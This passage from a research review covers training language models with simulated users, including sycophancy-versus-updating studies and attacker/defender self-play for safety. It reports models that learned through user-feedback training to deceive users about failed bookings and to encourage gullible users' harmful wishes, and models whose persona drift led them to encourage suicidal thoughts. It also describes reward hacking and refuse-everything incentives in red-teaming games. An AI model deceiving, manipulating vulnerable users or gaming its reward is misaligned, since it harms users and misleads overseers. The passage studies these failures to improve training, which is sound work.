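| Role-play, real openings and descriptions | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Real conversations, no simulator | 67.9% | 61.0% |

Suh's group concludes that more realistic role-play helps but does not close the gap. Most of that help came from the real openings. In a direct comparison, the target whose partners had both real openings and descriptions won 51.0% of the time, within the margin of error, against the target whose partners had only real openings. The group repeated the four-partner comparison on an even smaller target, with 1.5 billion parameters, and got the same ranking.

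The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over plain role-play was largest in creative writing, where the target met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements. There was no clear difference in mathematics or coding. This fits the idea that the partner teaches the target how to deal with a user but barely changes the target's ability to solve problems.

The last row of the table is a control with no simulated user. The target received real WildChat conversations up to some point and wrote one reply, which the judges scored. This did as well on WildBench as training with the fine-tuned simulator, and better than every kind of role-play. WildBench favours this method because it also tests single replies to existing conversations. Even so, a developer who has real conversations but only a role-play simulator may get better results by training on the conversations directly.

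### Larger simulators

Running a poor role-play simulator on a better model may not fix it. Suh's team tried the role-play simulator with descriptions on two newer models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and reports no significant gain from scale. The resulting targets beat the untrained one 60.0% and 63.3% of the time, against 61.3% with the original model. In a direct comparison of the two newer models, though, the target trained with the larger one won 53.3% of the time with a margin of 2.7 points, so the larger model may help slightly.

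Fine-tuned simulators gained more from added size. Targets trained with simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the untrained target 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time, respectively. Nearly all of the improvement came between 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger simulators also predicted real users' messages better, which the researchers suggest explains the gain. A stronger role-play model writes more fluently, but that doesn't make its messages more like a real user's.

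### Meeting an unfamiliar partner

Suh and colleagues then tested every target with every partner. They added a second fine-tuned simulator that none of the targets had encountered in training. It was trained on later WildChat conversations with different assistants. Scores range from 0 to 100, and each column shows one target.

| Partner in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-play | Role-play, real openings | Role-play, openings and descriptions | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
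|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play, openings and descriptions | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Some partners are easier to please than others, so a raw score of 88 with one does not mean the same as 88 with another. It is fairer to look at the gain over the untrained target with the same partner. If $S_{ij}$ is the score of a target trained with partner $i$ and tested with partner $j$, and $S_{0j}$ is the untrained target's score with partner $j$, the gain is

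$$G_{ij} = S_{ij} - S_{0j}$$

A model trained with plain role-play gained 20.0 points when tested with the partner it trained with, but only 11.9 with the unfamiliar fine-tuned simulator, so about 40% of its improvement depended on the partner. A model trained with the first fine-tuned simulator gained 21.6 points with that simulator, 21.7 with the second one and 20.2 with plain role-play, so almost none of its improvement depended on the partner.

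The descriptions look more useful here than on WildBench. They raised the score from 74.7 to 76.8 with the second fine-tuned simulator. A little variety in the partner's manner apparently helped the target in whole conversations with a simulated user it had not trained with, though it did little for single replies.

With the fine-tuned simulator as the test partner, scores fell in longer conversations, and they fell faster for the target trained on role-play with real openings than for the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. With the role-play partner, the gap between the two targets stayed about the same as conversations got longer. Suh's group suggests that errors compound because the role-play target was never trained on awkward follow-ups, and each weak reply leads to a situation even less like its training. Selection may explain part of the decline. The fine-tuned simulator can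 leave once its request is met, so the longer conversations probably contain the harder requests.

These scores came from the two judges that had supplied the training reward. By their scores, the target trained with plain role-play improved by about 12 points even with partners fine-tuned on real users, but participants in the user study could hardly tell it from the untrained model. The study covered only writing, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but the target may also have learned to produce what these judges score highly. A developer who wants to detect overfitting to the judge as well as to the partner has to change both for the evaluation.

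### How far the result reaches

The user study compared only the plainest role-play simulator with the fine-tuned one, so it is unclear whether people would have noticed the benefit of real openings or descriptions. The largest target model had 3 billion parameters, and all the conversations were in English. Suh and colleagues also appear to have trained each combination of partner and target only once. Their confidence intervals account for the limited number of test conversations but not for variation between training runs.

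None of the partners was openly hostile. The impatient user could say "just answer", but no partner in the set argued for a false claim or tried to talk the target out of its character, and no test measured whether the target could withstand such behavior. The fine-tuned simulator is unlikely to have behaved this way either, because the version of WildChat it learned from excludes conversations that automatic filters marked as toxic.

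The experiment also changed several properties of the partner at once. A simulator trained on real users' messages is more realistic than a role-play simulator, is far better at ending conversations at the right time, and probably produces a wider range of behaviour. The results show that these differences together make the simulator more useful, but not how much each one contributes.

Earlier work also shows that training with a role-play simulator can benefit real people. Wu and colleagues trained and tested COLLABLLM with a role-play simulator based on GPT-4o-mini. In their study of 201 people writing documents, the model raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut their time by 10.4%. Suh's group used the same role-play instructions and much of the same study design, but found no benefit.

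One likely reason is the reward. Suh's judges gave a general score for helpfulness. Wu's team scored each simulated conversation as

$$R = S(\hat{y}, y_g) - \min(\lambda N, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}$$

Here $S$ compares the final product $\hat{y}$ with a reference $y_g$, such as the original article, $N$ is the number of tokens the user reads and writes, and $R_{\text{judge}}$ is a judge's rating of how engaging the assistant was. A compliant simulated user cannot make a poor article resemble the reference, so it is harder for the assistant to raise $S$ by exploiting the user. Wu's target was also larger, at 8 billion parameters, and the two studies differ in other ways, so the comparison does not establish that the reward caused the different results. It does suggest that a developer can compensate for some of a simulated user's faults by measuring the result of the conversation directly.

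### When a random student was the better partner

More realistic simulated users have not always produced better results. In *Comparing User Simulation Models For Dialog Strategy Learning*, Ai, Tetreault and Litman (2007) trained a spoken physics tutor to choose between strong feedback, such as "This is great!", and weak feedback, such as "Well...", so that students would sound certain as often as possible. They built three simulated students from only 130 dialogues with 26 real students.

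The *probabilistic* student gave correct or incorrect answers, in a certain or uncertain tone, about as often as real students had after the same question and feedback. The *restricted random* student answered the question it was asked but chose among the four combinations of correctness and certainty with equal probability. The *totally random* student picked at random from the recorded answers to all questions. Each student produced 40,000 training dialogues, and the researchers tested every learned policy in 500 dialogues with the probabilistic student.

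In one configuration, the policy trained with the restricted random student achieved above-median certainty in 390 of the 500 dialogues. The policy trained with the probabilistic student did so in 222, even though it was tested with its own training partner, and the policy trained with the totally random student did so in 192. The policy trained with the restricted random student also came first on this measure in the other three configurations, but its average share of certain answers was clearly better in only one of the four.

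Ai and colleagues attribute the result to coverage. About a quarter of the possible situations never occurred in the real dialogues, so the probabilistic student seldom produced them and the tutor had little practice with them. Of the situations that were common in the test, 76% were also common in training with the restricted random student, 70% with the probabilistic one and 65% with the totally random one. The totally random student got 90% of its answers wrong and spent its time deep in sequences of corrections that real students rarely reach.

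This explanation is incomplete because the restricted random student, as the paper describes it, chooses its tone without regard to the feedback it has just received. It can expose the tutor to many situations, but it gives hardly any information on which feedback makes a student more certain, which is what the training was meant to teach. Some of the policy's success may therefore be accidental. The researchers call their results preliminary, and they did not test the policies on people.

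In the doctoral thesis *User Simulation for Spoken Dialog System Development*, Ai (2009) distinguished simulated users for learning a strategy from those for testing a finished system. Those used for learning need not always be realistic. In testing, a simulated user built from the statistics of real behaviour gave results similar to those from people. This distinction fits the evidence better than a general preference for random users.

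### Training with a population of partners

A developer can also broaden coverage by training with many partners who behave differently. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Strength Lies in Differences!*, did this for two tasks in which the agent and the user want different things. In one, the agent haggles as the buyer of a second-hand item, and in the other it tries to persuade someone to give to charity.

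The first test used an existing agent that had trained with a single simulated user. On average, this training raised the share of successful purchases by 14 percentage points. The gain was 23 points with sellers described as open to experience, but the success rate fell by 2 points with neurotic sellers. Finding such a loss requires a separate score for each kind of seller, because an average over all sellers combines it with the gains.

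The researchers then built 40 training partners. Each had a personality trait, a decision-making style and a set of ways to resist persuasion, such as offering a counterargument or doubting the charity. Training left the agent's language model unchanged and affected only a small separate model that chose the next tactic, such as an appeal to emotion. The table shows results for versions of the agent without an extra component that guessed what the user was thinking.

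| Partners in training | Purchases agreed | Share of the bargaining range won | Donations secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 58.6% | 0.31 | 32.3% |
| 10 personas | 63.8% | 0.35 | 47.0% |
| 40 | 69.9% | 0.39 | 51.3% |

The comparison between 10 and 40 partners is more informative than the one between 1 and 10. The single partner had no assigned personality and may have been easier to persuade, so the number of partners wasn't the only difference. The partners in the two larger groups were created in the same way. Ten personas cover at most half of the 20 combinations of trait and style, and the agent trained with 40 partners did better on all three measures than the agent trained with 10.

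For the first 400 or so training conversations, the agents with several partners improved more slowly than the agent with one. They overtook it after about 500. In the bargaining task, the single-partner agent began to get worse after about 600.

The 300 simulated users in the test came from the same 20 combinations as the training partners, so the result shows better performance across a known range of users, not with new kinds. Zhang and colleagues also had people talk to the agents, and the full version did better than the one trained with a single user. But the full version also included the component for reading users, so the human test does not isolate the effect of variety. The tasks also reward the agent for getting its way, which is a poor model for an assistant. A target trained this way with the cook might learn which emotional appeal persuades him instead of finding out about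 his pressure cooker.

### Rewarding adaptation

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, tested an agent with simulated users whose preferences it had not met in training. They defined 20 preferences about how an agent should communicate, such as asking no questions, asking only at the start, or replying in the JSON data format. They used 12 for training and kept 8 for testing. The agent received a deliberately vague request, either to find the parts of a program that needed changing or to research a question. The simulated user could see the precise version of the request and answer questions about it.

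The reward had three parts. The first measured success at the task. The second added 0.05 if every question was easy for the user to answer, and subtracted 0.1 or 0.5 for each question that wasted the user's time or made them do extra work. The third added 0.05 for respecting the user's preference and subtracted a penalty for each violation.

With all three parts, the agent also improved on the 8 unseen preferences. Without the third part, it improved for about 100 training steps and then began to ignore what users wanted. Its compliance with the request for JSON, one of the unseen preferences, fell from nearly 100% to about 30%.

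This second agent had practised on the same range of users. After training, it respected 47% of preferences on the programming task, down from 69% before training, while the agent with the full reward respected 89%. Meeting varied users therefore did not teach the second agent to treat them differently. If the reward ignores whether a user wanted a short answer, the same reply earns the same reward whatever the user prefers.

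The experiment provides less evidence about the value of variety itself, because Sun and colleagues did not train a version with only one kind of user. The preferences also seem to have been stated openly, so respecting a new one would be closer to following an unfamiliar instruction than to working out what an unfamiliar person wants.

They also replaced GPT-5-Nano, which had played the user in training, with four other models. Task scores on the programming problems stayed between 55 and 58. Scores varied more for asking only easy questions (75 to 89) and for respecting preferences (83 to 96). The user model also graded the questions and many of the preferences, so replacing it probably changed the grader as well as the partner, which makes it hard to tell which change caused the variation.

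Thirty-three people with programming experience then used the trained agent, the original model and GPT-5. They rated the trained agent 3.75 overall, above the original's 3.45 and close to GPT-5's 3.79, although GPT-5 solved more of the problems. But the trained agent asked people more demanding questions than the original did, despite the training penalty for such questions. The simulated user was given the precise request, so it could answer at once, whereas a person had to look things up.

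### Realism and coverage

A simulated partner can fail to create a difficult situation, or create it and then react in the wrong way. For example, a role-play cook who politely accepts everything never creates the difficult situation. A cook who randomly thanks the model being trained or storms off creates it often, but his reactions don't depend on the explanation he heard.

Coverage therefore affects which situations the target practises in, and realism affects what it learns from them. The experiments by Suh and colleagues provide the strongest evidence here because they ended with tests on real people, and their results support using partners grounded in real behaviour. Zhang's results support adding variety, but only within one family of simulated users. The tutoring study is a warning that a simulator built from a small sample of real behaviour can leave gaps. A large sample can also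 leave gaps if someone has filtered out the rude users.

A sensible compromise is to use a fine-tuned simulator for most conversations and add purpose-built partners for situations that are rare in the data but where mistakes are serious. None of these studies tried that mixture. One risk is that a purpose-built hostile user may react unrealistically, and the model being trained could learn to placate anger unlike that of real users.

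The developer would still have to choose the weights. In the invented example, equal weights lead to policy 2, which gains 30 points with hostile users and loses 10 with cooperative ones. If only one user in fifty is hostile and none is vague, the average user is worse off by about 9 points. That loss may be justified if a failure with a hostile user means giving dangerous advice rather than just a curt reply.

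## Teaching a model when to hold its position and when to yield

A developer who adds hostile partners also has to decide how often they should be right. Suppose the target tells the cook that pasta cooks faster at altitude, and he replies angrily that in an open pot it takes longer. He is as insistent as before, but this time he is right, and the target should change its answer. A target can learn to ignore valid corrections if its challengers in training are always wrong, or to give way to anyone who objects if they are always right.

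### How often the challenger is right

Suppose that in every training dialogue the user disputes the target's answer and proposes another, and exactly one of the two answers is correct. Let $q$ be the share of dialogues in which the user is right. A target that never changes its answer scores $1-q$, and one that always adopts the user's answer scores $q$. If users are right in 5% of dialogues, never changing the answer scores 95%. If they are right in half, both policies score 50%, and the target has to weigh the reasons given to do better.

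A target that weighs reasons will make some mistakes. If it keeps a correct answer with probability $h$ and accepts a correct objection with probability $u$, it scores

$$A = (1-q)\,h + q\,u$$

With $h$ and $u$ both at 0.9, this is 90% whatever the value of $q$. That is far better than 50% but worse than 95%, so training favours stubbornness over fairly good judgement when challengers are rarely right. Judgement this good scores higher than stubbornness only when challengers are right in more than 10% of dialogues.

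Each kind of pressure has to accompany both true and false claims, even when equal numbers of challengers are right and wrong. If the correct challengers are always polite and the mistaken ones always angry, the target can score 100% by yielding to polite challengers and resisting angry ones, whatever they claim.

### Practising only with mistaken users

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy under Pressure*, trained models only on challenges from users who were wrong. Each dialogue in their method, Pressure-Tune, begins with a multiple-choice science question that the assistant has answered correctly. The user says the answer is wrong and proposes an incorrect option chosen at random. A stronger model, given the correct answer in its prompt, then writes a rationale that rejects the user's option and defends the original answer. The team made 11,190 of these dialogues and used supervised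 fine-tuning to teach small open models to reproduce the rationale and the final answer.

They tested the models on new questions from the same collection, ARC-Challenge. Whether or not a model's first answer was correct, the user proposed a different answer that was wrong. The table shows how often models adopted the user's answer, before and after training.

| Model | After a correct first answer | After an incorrect first answer | Accuracy without a challenge |
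|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.1% → 12.5% | 80.5% → 24.6% | 81.2% → 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.3% → 41.7% | 100% → 77.0% | 89.8% → 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.1% → 12.0% | 99.6% → 34.2% | 80.3% → 76.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 45.1% → 1.0% | 89.7% → 23.1% | 85.2% → 85.2% |

The models became much harder to mislead, usually with little loss of accuracy, and the improvement carried over to GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of science questions. But the user is wrong in both tests, as in all the training dialogues, so a model that ignored every objection would get a perfect result. The paper claims that its models still respond to valid feedback, but these tests cannot show whether they do.

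The format of the rationales may also encourage stubbornness. The stronger model is prompted to open with a sentence such as "I maintain that" one option is incorrect and the other correct, and then give its reasons. A model trained on these rationales learns to state its answer before reconsidering the question.

### Practising with both kinds of challenger

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had already tested the effects of one-sided practice. They had two language models debate trivia questions, rather than using simulated users. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies. The persuading model appealed to logic, emotion or credibility, and the responding model was either receptive or resistant. The replies formed a tree of possible conversations.

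The group scored each reply $y$ by whether its answer was correct and how many correct answers followed from it:

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in \text{children}(y)} s(y')$$

When two alternative replies gave different answers, the one with the higher score became the preferred reply in a training pair. Some pairs taught the model to resist a false claim and others to accept a true one. Pairs that taught resistance were more common, so the group discarded some to make the numbers equal. It also trained versions of the model on only one kind of pair. All versions used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies, followed by DPO.

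In half of the test dialogues, the model's side had the correct answer and the other speaker argued for a wrong one, and in the other half the positions were reversed.

| Training | Mistral 7B: keeps a correct answer | Mistral 7B: accepts a true correction | Llama 3.1 70B: keeps a correct answer | Llama 3.1 70B: accepts a true correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
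| Accepting only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resisting only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training only to resist made both models much worse at accepting corrections. A test that counted only abandoned answers would have missed this. When a user asked the resist-only Llama whether it was sure, its accuracy dropped by 0.4 points, compared with 33 points for the untrained model. But training had already lowered its accuracy before the challenge from 73% to 44%, because some training runs had produced a model that refused to answer questions. The balanced model's accuracy was about 73% both before and after the challenge.

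Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also looked at what made a balanced 8-billion-parameter Llama change its answer. A simple statistical model predicted its decision about 96% of the time from the probabilities the Llama assigned to the two competing answers. How confident the speakers sounded made no significant difference. Relying on those probabilities is sensible for trivia questions, where the model may recognise a correct answer that it failed to produce. It would help less with the cook's pressure cooker, because the target can't work out what is in his kitchen from general knowledge.

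### Separating evidence from insistence

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly than earlier work whether training a model to resist pressure also makes it less likely to change its answer when it should. It measures two rates. The *yielding rate* is how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one without giving a reason. The *updating rate* is how often it corrects a wrong answer after reading a reference note that supports the right one. The study tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on questions about facts, common misconceptions and mathematics.

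Before any extra training, Llama 3.1 8B yielded in 70.5% of cases on average and updated in 60.7%. When the user presented the same note as their own opinion, updating fell to 53.9%. The other models also updated less often when the evidence came from the user.

The group then used DPO to train each model to resist pressure, to update on evidence, or to do both. Training models only to resist pressure reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, at least one measure of updating also fell, though sometimes by only a point or two. On one fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1's yielding rate fell by 32.9 points, but its updating rate fell by 53.7 points with a plain note and 48.9 when the note came from the user.

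Training on both reduced the problem without removing it. On the same dataset, yielding fell by 26.4 points and updating rose slightly. But in seven of the 16 combinations the two abilities did not improve together. Qwen3 8B, which already resisted pressure well, yielded more often on all four datasets after it was trained to resist. Developers should therefore check whether a model yields too easily before training it to resist pressure.

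The reference notes in these tests always support the correct answer, and the suggestions made without support are always wrong. A model could do well by trusting anything that looks like a reference note, but a user with an invented source would then fool it. Simulated users who challenge the model in training should therefore be able to give reasons whether they are right or wrong, so that the model has to examine the reasons.

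Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, built a similar contrast into their training data. For each question $Q$, they wrote a text $C$ that supports one position and a text $C'$ that supports the opposite. The user claims authority and always asserts the first position, with increasing force $P_1$, $P_2$ or $P_3$. A model $\pi$ should then satisfy two conditions:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid P_j, C, Q) = \pi(\cdot \mid \emptyset, C, Q) \qquad\qquad \pi(\cdot \mid P_j, C, Q) \neq \pi(\cdot \mid P_j, C', Q)$$

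The left-hand condition requires the answer to stay the same when pressure is added but the evidence does not change ($\emptyset$ means no pressure), so a model that always agrees with the user fails it. The right-hand condition requires the answer to change when the evidence is reversed, which rules out a model that never changes its answer.

The researchers trained five models with GRPO on 800 question groups. The reward compared each answer under pressure with the model's own answer to the same text without pressure, so the method could also be used on matters of opinion. The models became less sensitive to pressure and more sensitive to evidence. For Gemma 2 on factual questions, a measure of how much its answers changed as pressure increased fell from 0.037 to 0.024, and the difference between its answers to opposing texts rose from 0.33 to 0.42. These measurements may overstate the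 gain because the same small language model supplied both them and the rewards. But on a separate test with forms of pressure absent from training, one kind of sycophancy fell by up to 17 points.

The reward has two weaknesses. If the model misreads the evidence without pressure, training teaches it to keep that misreading under pressure. And as the formula is written, one penalty applies whenever the answer supports the user's position, even if the evidence supports it too. That could make the model reluctant to agree with users who are right.

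Models trained with reinforcement learning can also remain willing to accept true corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested its trained models on 1,000 questions they had first answered incorrectly. The user suggested the right answer but admitted to being unsure. A Qwen model accepted the correction 79.6% of the time and a Mistral model 64.8%, both higher than with the other methods tested. LLaMA2 accepted slightly more corrections when prompted to reason step by step than when trained with reinforcement learning, but the prompted model resisted false suggestions poorly, so acceptance is also misleading when measured alone.

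*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that sycophancy and useful updating tend to move together in both frontier and open models, so a model with a low sycophancy score may just rarely change its answers. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) tests for sycophancy and stubbornness together. The model answers a question, then gets it again with a passage that supports a second answer and a message in which the user asserts a third. Repeating its first answer counts as stubbornness, adopting the user's as sycophancy, and adopting the passage's as a successful update. The passages are deliberately counterfactual, so the test rewards a model for following the passage and doesn't show whether it can judge a source.

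### Time to reconsider

An objection without reasons can still usefully prompt a model to check its answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions and then said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3 4B had at most 96 tokens for its reply, it abandoned 8.4% of its correct answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. Overall accuracy fell by 1.3 points with the short limit, within the margin of error, and rose by 5.7 points with the long one.

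If $a$ is the accuracy before the challenge, $k$ the share of correct answers abandoned and $c$ the share of wrong answers corrected, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

A challenge therefore helps only when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. For Qwen3 4B with long replies, that threshold is about 76%, above its initial accuracy of 66%. If the same rates held on easier questions that it answered correctly 95% of the time, the challenge would lower accuracy by nearly 11 points. Similarly, a target trained with equal numbers of right and wrong challengers could yield too readily in use if its answers are usually correct.

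Lee tested only models of at most 8 billion parameters, with one fixed objection. *Not One Belief* (2026), however, found that challenges that offered no argument led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones, so the benefit is not general. Even so, a developer who allows only short replies in simulated conversations may give the target model no chance to check its work, and so train it to hold or yield by reflex.

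A target also has to make it clear when it is holding its position. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined replies to false claims in five languages and found that models tended to correct users indirectly and mix in affirmation. In a study with 300 people, the researchers found that this ambiguity may leave misconceptions uncorrected. The cook deserves to hear that his pot does boil sooner, but if the reply leads with praise for his experience, he may miss the sentence telling him to add a few minutes. (A target that corrects people in a defensive tone has a different fault, one of character rather than judgement.)

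### When the user's approval is the reward

In the experiments so far, the developer decides whether the target should have yielded. The developer can instead reward whatever the simulated user likes. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what this can teach a model.

The researchers created four kinds of conversation, in which users sought help with a personal problem, asked the assistant to book a ticket, asked whether to try something harmful, or asked political questions. A language model played each user and rated the replies. After each round, the researchers trained the target model, Llama 3 8B, on highly and poorly rated conversations, using an algorithm that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used the updated model in the next round of conversations.

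At first, all users rewarded harmful behaviour in some situations. The target model learned to encourage people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence. It also learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had returned an error that the user could not see.

For the personal problems, the researchers then made most users independent people who gave sensible ratings. A small share were *gameable*, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, and their background information suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the target learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while it behaved properly with everyone else. This also happened when the prompts did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

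Even such a small group can change which policy earns the highest average reward. Suppose ordinary users give 1 point for honest advice, and gameable users give 1 point only for encouragement. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone honest advice averages 0.98 points, while encouraging the gameable users and giving everyone else honest advice averages 1. A target that can tell the two groups apart can therefore gain reward from gameable users without losing any from ordinary ones. Lowering the share of gameable users weakens this incentive but doesn't reverse it. The share mattered more in the earlier example of hostile and cooperative partners because each policy treated all partners the same way.

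Adding standard safety data to each training round, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the personal conversations. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from training helped more, but in the booking task the target stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling.

When 2% of users were gameable, the target scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so these tests did not reveal the problem. To find such behaviour, a developer has to test each type of user separately, in conversations like those used for training.

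The experiment shows what a flawed reward can teach a model, but gives little evidence of how often this happens in deployed products. The conversations had only one or two exchanges, and all the ratings were simulated. Williams and colleagues describe one of their settings, in which harmful actions always turned out well for the user, as unrealistic. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour. The team cites a concurrent study in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators, although the evaluators were judging factual answers and code rather than seeking personal advice.

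### Conversations that move a model out of character

Users can also change a model's behaviour without rewarding it or arguing with it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how far three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, moved from their usual character in simulated conversations.

The researchers first recorded each model's internal activity, as lists of numbers, while it played up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester, and while it answered normally. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the normal assistant to get a direction $v$, the *Assistant Axis*. For a later reply with average activity $h$, the product $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how close the model is to its normal character. The researchers call movement away from that character *persona drift*.

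They then simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. For each subject they wrote five user profiles with 20 topics each, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. To limit the influence of any one simulator, they repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user.

All three models stayed close to their normal character when they helped with code or writing. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI, whichever model played the user. The content of the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis. It explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Bounded tasks, technical questions and requests for edits kept models in character. Four kinds of message were linked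 to drift:

- pressing the model to reflect on its own nature
- demanding that it describe what its experience feels like
- asking it to write in a particular literary voice
- disclosing emotional vulnerability

A model can drift from its usual character to play an angel as well as a demon, so drift is not harmful in itself. In a separate test, the researchers gave models a role and then asked a harmful question. Models complied more often the further the role took them from their normal character, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. That test used role instructions, so the evidence of harm to distressed users comes from individual conversations.

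In one conversation, a simulated user told Qwen that they were afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. Qwen promised to always be there, supported the user's withdrawal from other people and missed a possible reference to suicide. In another, Llama came to claim a special bond with a user who had grown attached to it, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

Lu and colleagues reduced the drift by preventing a model's internal activity from falling below a typical value on the axis. This cut harmful replies to prompts that assigned a harmful role by nearly 60% without lowering scores on general tests. When the researchers replayed the distressed users' messages with this limit in place, the models suggested contact with other people. But the messages were fixed, so the simulated users could not react to the improved replies. The researchers also did not study real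 users in distress or train a model on the conversations.

### Distress and manipulation

A partner profile labeled only "emotional" can produce two different users. A manipulative user describes despair to get something the target should refuse, such as another person's home address. A distressed user may have no such aim and may not be asking for anything. Both put pressure on the target, but if it treats the distressed user as an opponent, it will withhold the support the person needs.

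If every tearful user in training is lying, the target can learn to treat distress as a trick. If every one is sincere and the reward comes from the user's approval, it can learn to say whatever comforts them, as the target did with gameable users. The developer therefore needs both sincere and lying users, some of whom open with the same messages, and a judge that can see each user's profile but doesn't simply copy the user's rating.

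The target often cannot tell whether a user is lying or in real distress, so a good reply has to work for both. It can refuse to give the address, take the despair seriously, ask whether the person is safe and point them towards someone who can help. This does little harm if the user is lying. With a distressed user, the target must also hold some positions that are not about facts, such as declining to be their only companion, even when they plead with it to agree.

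Scoring these conversations is harder than scoring a trivia answer. Lu and colleagues deliberately do not define the best reply to a person at risk, and they do not claim that their improved replies meet that standard. A developer who wants to train a model with such partners would need people with clinical experience to help write the profiles and decide what the judge should reward.

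## Partners trained against the model they talk to

A partner with a fixed profile stops being useful once the target handles it well, because GRPO learns nothing when all the responses in a group get the same score. The developer can write harder profiles, or train the partner to keep finding conversations that the target handles badly. DIAL also trained its simulated users, but rewarded them for resembling real people. A partner rewarded only for exposing failures may write messages that no real user would send.

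Safety Self-Play, AdvGame, MAGIC and DACE are four methods from 2026 that train partners against the model they talk to. All four concern refusing harmful requests, which is much narrower than character. In their papers, the partner is called the attacker and the target is called the defender.

### The training loop

Each round starts from a *seed*, a plain request that someone has already labelled as harmful or harmless.

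1. The partner rewrites the seed so that the target will respond wrongly to it.
2. The target answers the rewritten request.
3. A judge model scores the exchange, and each side gets a reward.
4. Training updates the partner, the target or both, and the next round begins.

Write $s$ for the seed with its label, $x$ for the partner's message and $y$ for the target's reply. The partner $p_\phi$ and the target $\pi_\theta$ then have separate objectives:

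$$\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_P(s,x,y)\right] \qquad\qquad \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_T(s,x,y)\right] \qquad\qquad x \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid s),\quad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$$

The game is *zero-sum* when $R_P = -R_T$, so that whatever one side gains the other loses. The partner then searches for the worst case, and training pushes the target towards the worst-case objective.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, use the simplest version of this reward in Safety Self-Play. A judge gives each reply a score $S$ from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance with a harmful request. The rewards are

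$$R_P = \frac{S-1}{4} \qquad\qquad R_T = \frac{5-S}{4}$$

and always add up to 1, which has the same effect as adding up to zero. All 5,000 training seeds are harmful, so a target that refused every request it ever received would earn the maximum.

### Why the target's usefulness changes the game

To prevent this, Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless seeds. The target's reward has two parts:

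$$R_T = R_{\text{harm}} + R_{\text{ref}} \qquad\qquad R_P = -R_T + R_{\text{format}}$$

$R_{\text{harm}}$ is positive if the reply is safe and negative if it is not. $R_{\text{ref}}$ is positive if the target refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one, and negative otherwise. With a harmless seed, the partner therefore succeeds by making the request look suspicious enough for the target to refuse it. The partner also gets a small reward for writing in the required format.

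Wen's group proves that if a safe reply to every message exists, the target gives only safe replies once the game reaches equilibrium. Training only approximates that equilibrium, though, and the guarantee doesn't cover usefulness, since a target that refused everything would also be safe.

Apart from the format reward, MAGIC's game is still zero-sum. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that this makes the partner's task too easy. If a helpful answer to a harmless request is worth 2 points to the target, a refusal 1 and gibberish 0, a partner that receives the negative of these scores does best when the target writes gibberish. The partner can win by confusing the target, which teaches the target little about telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

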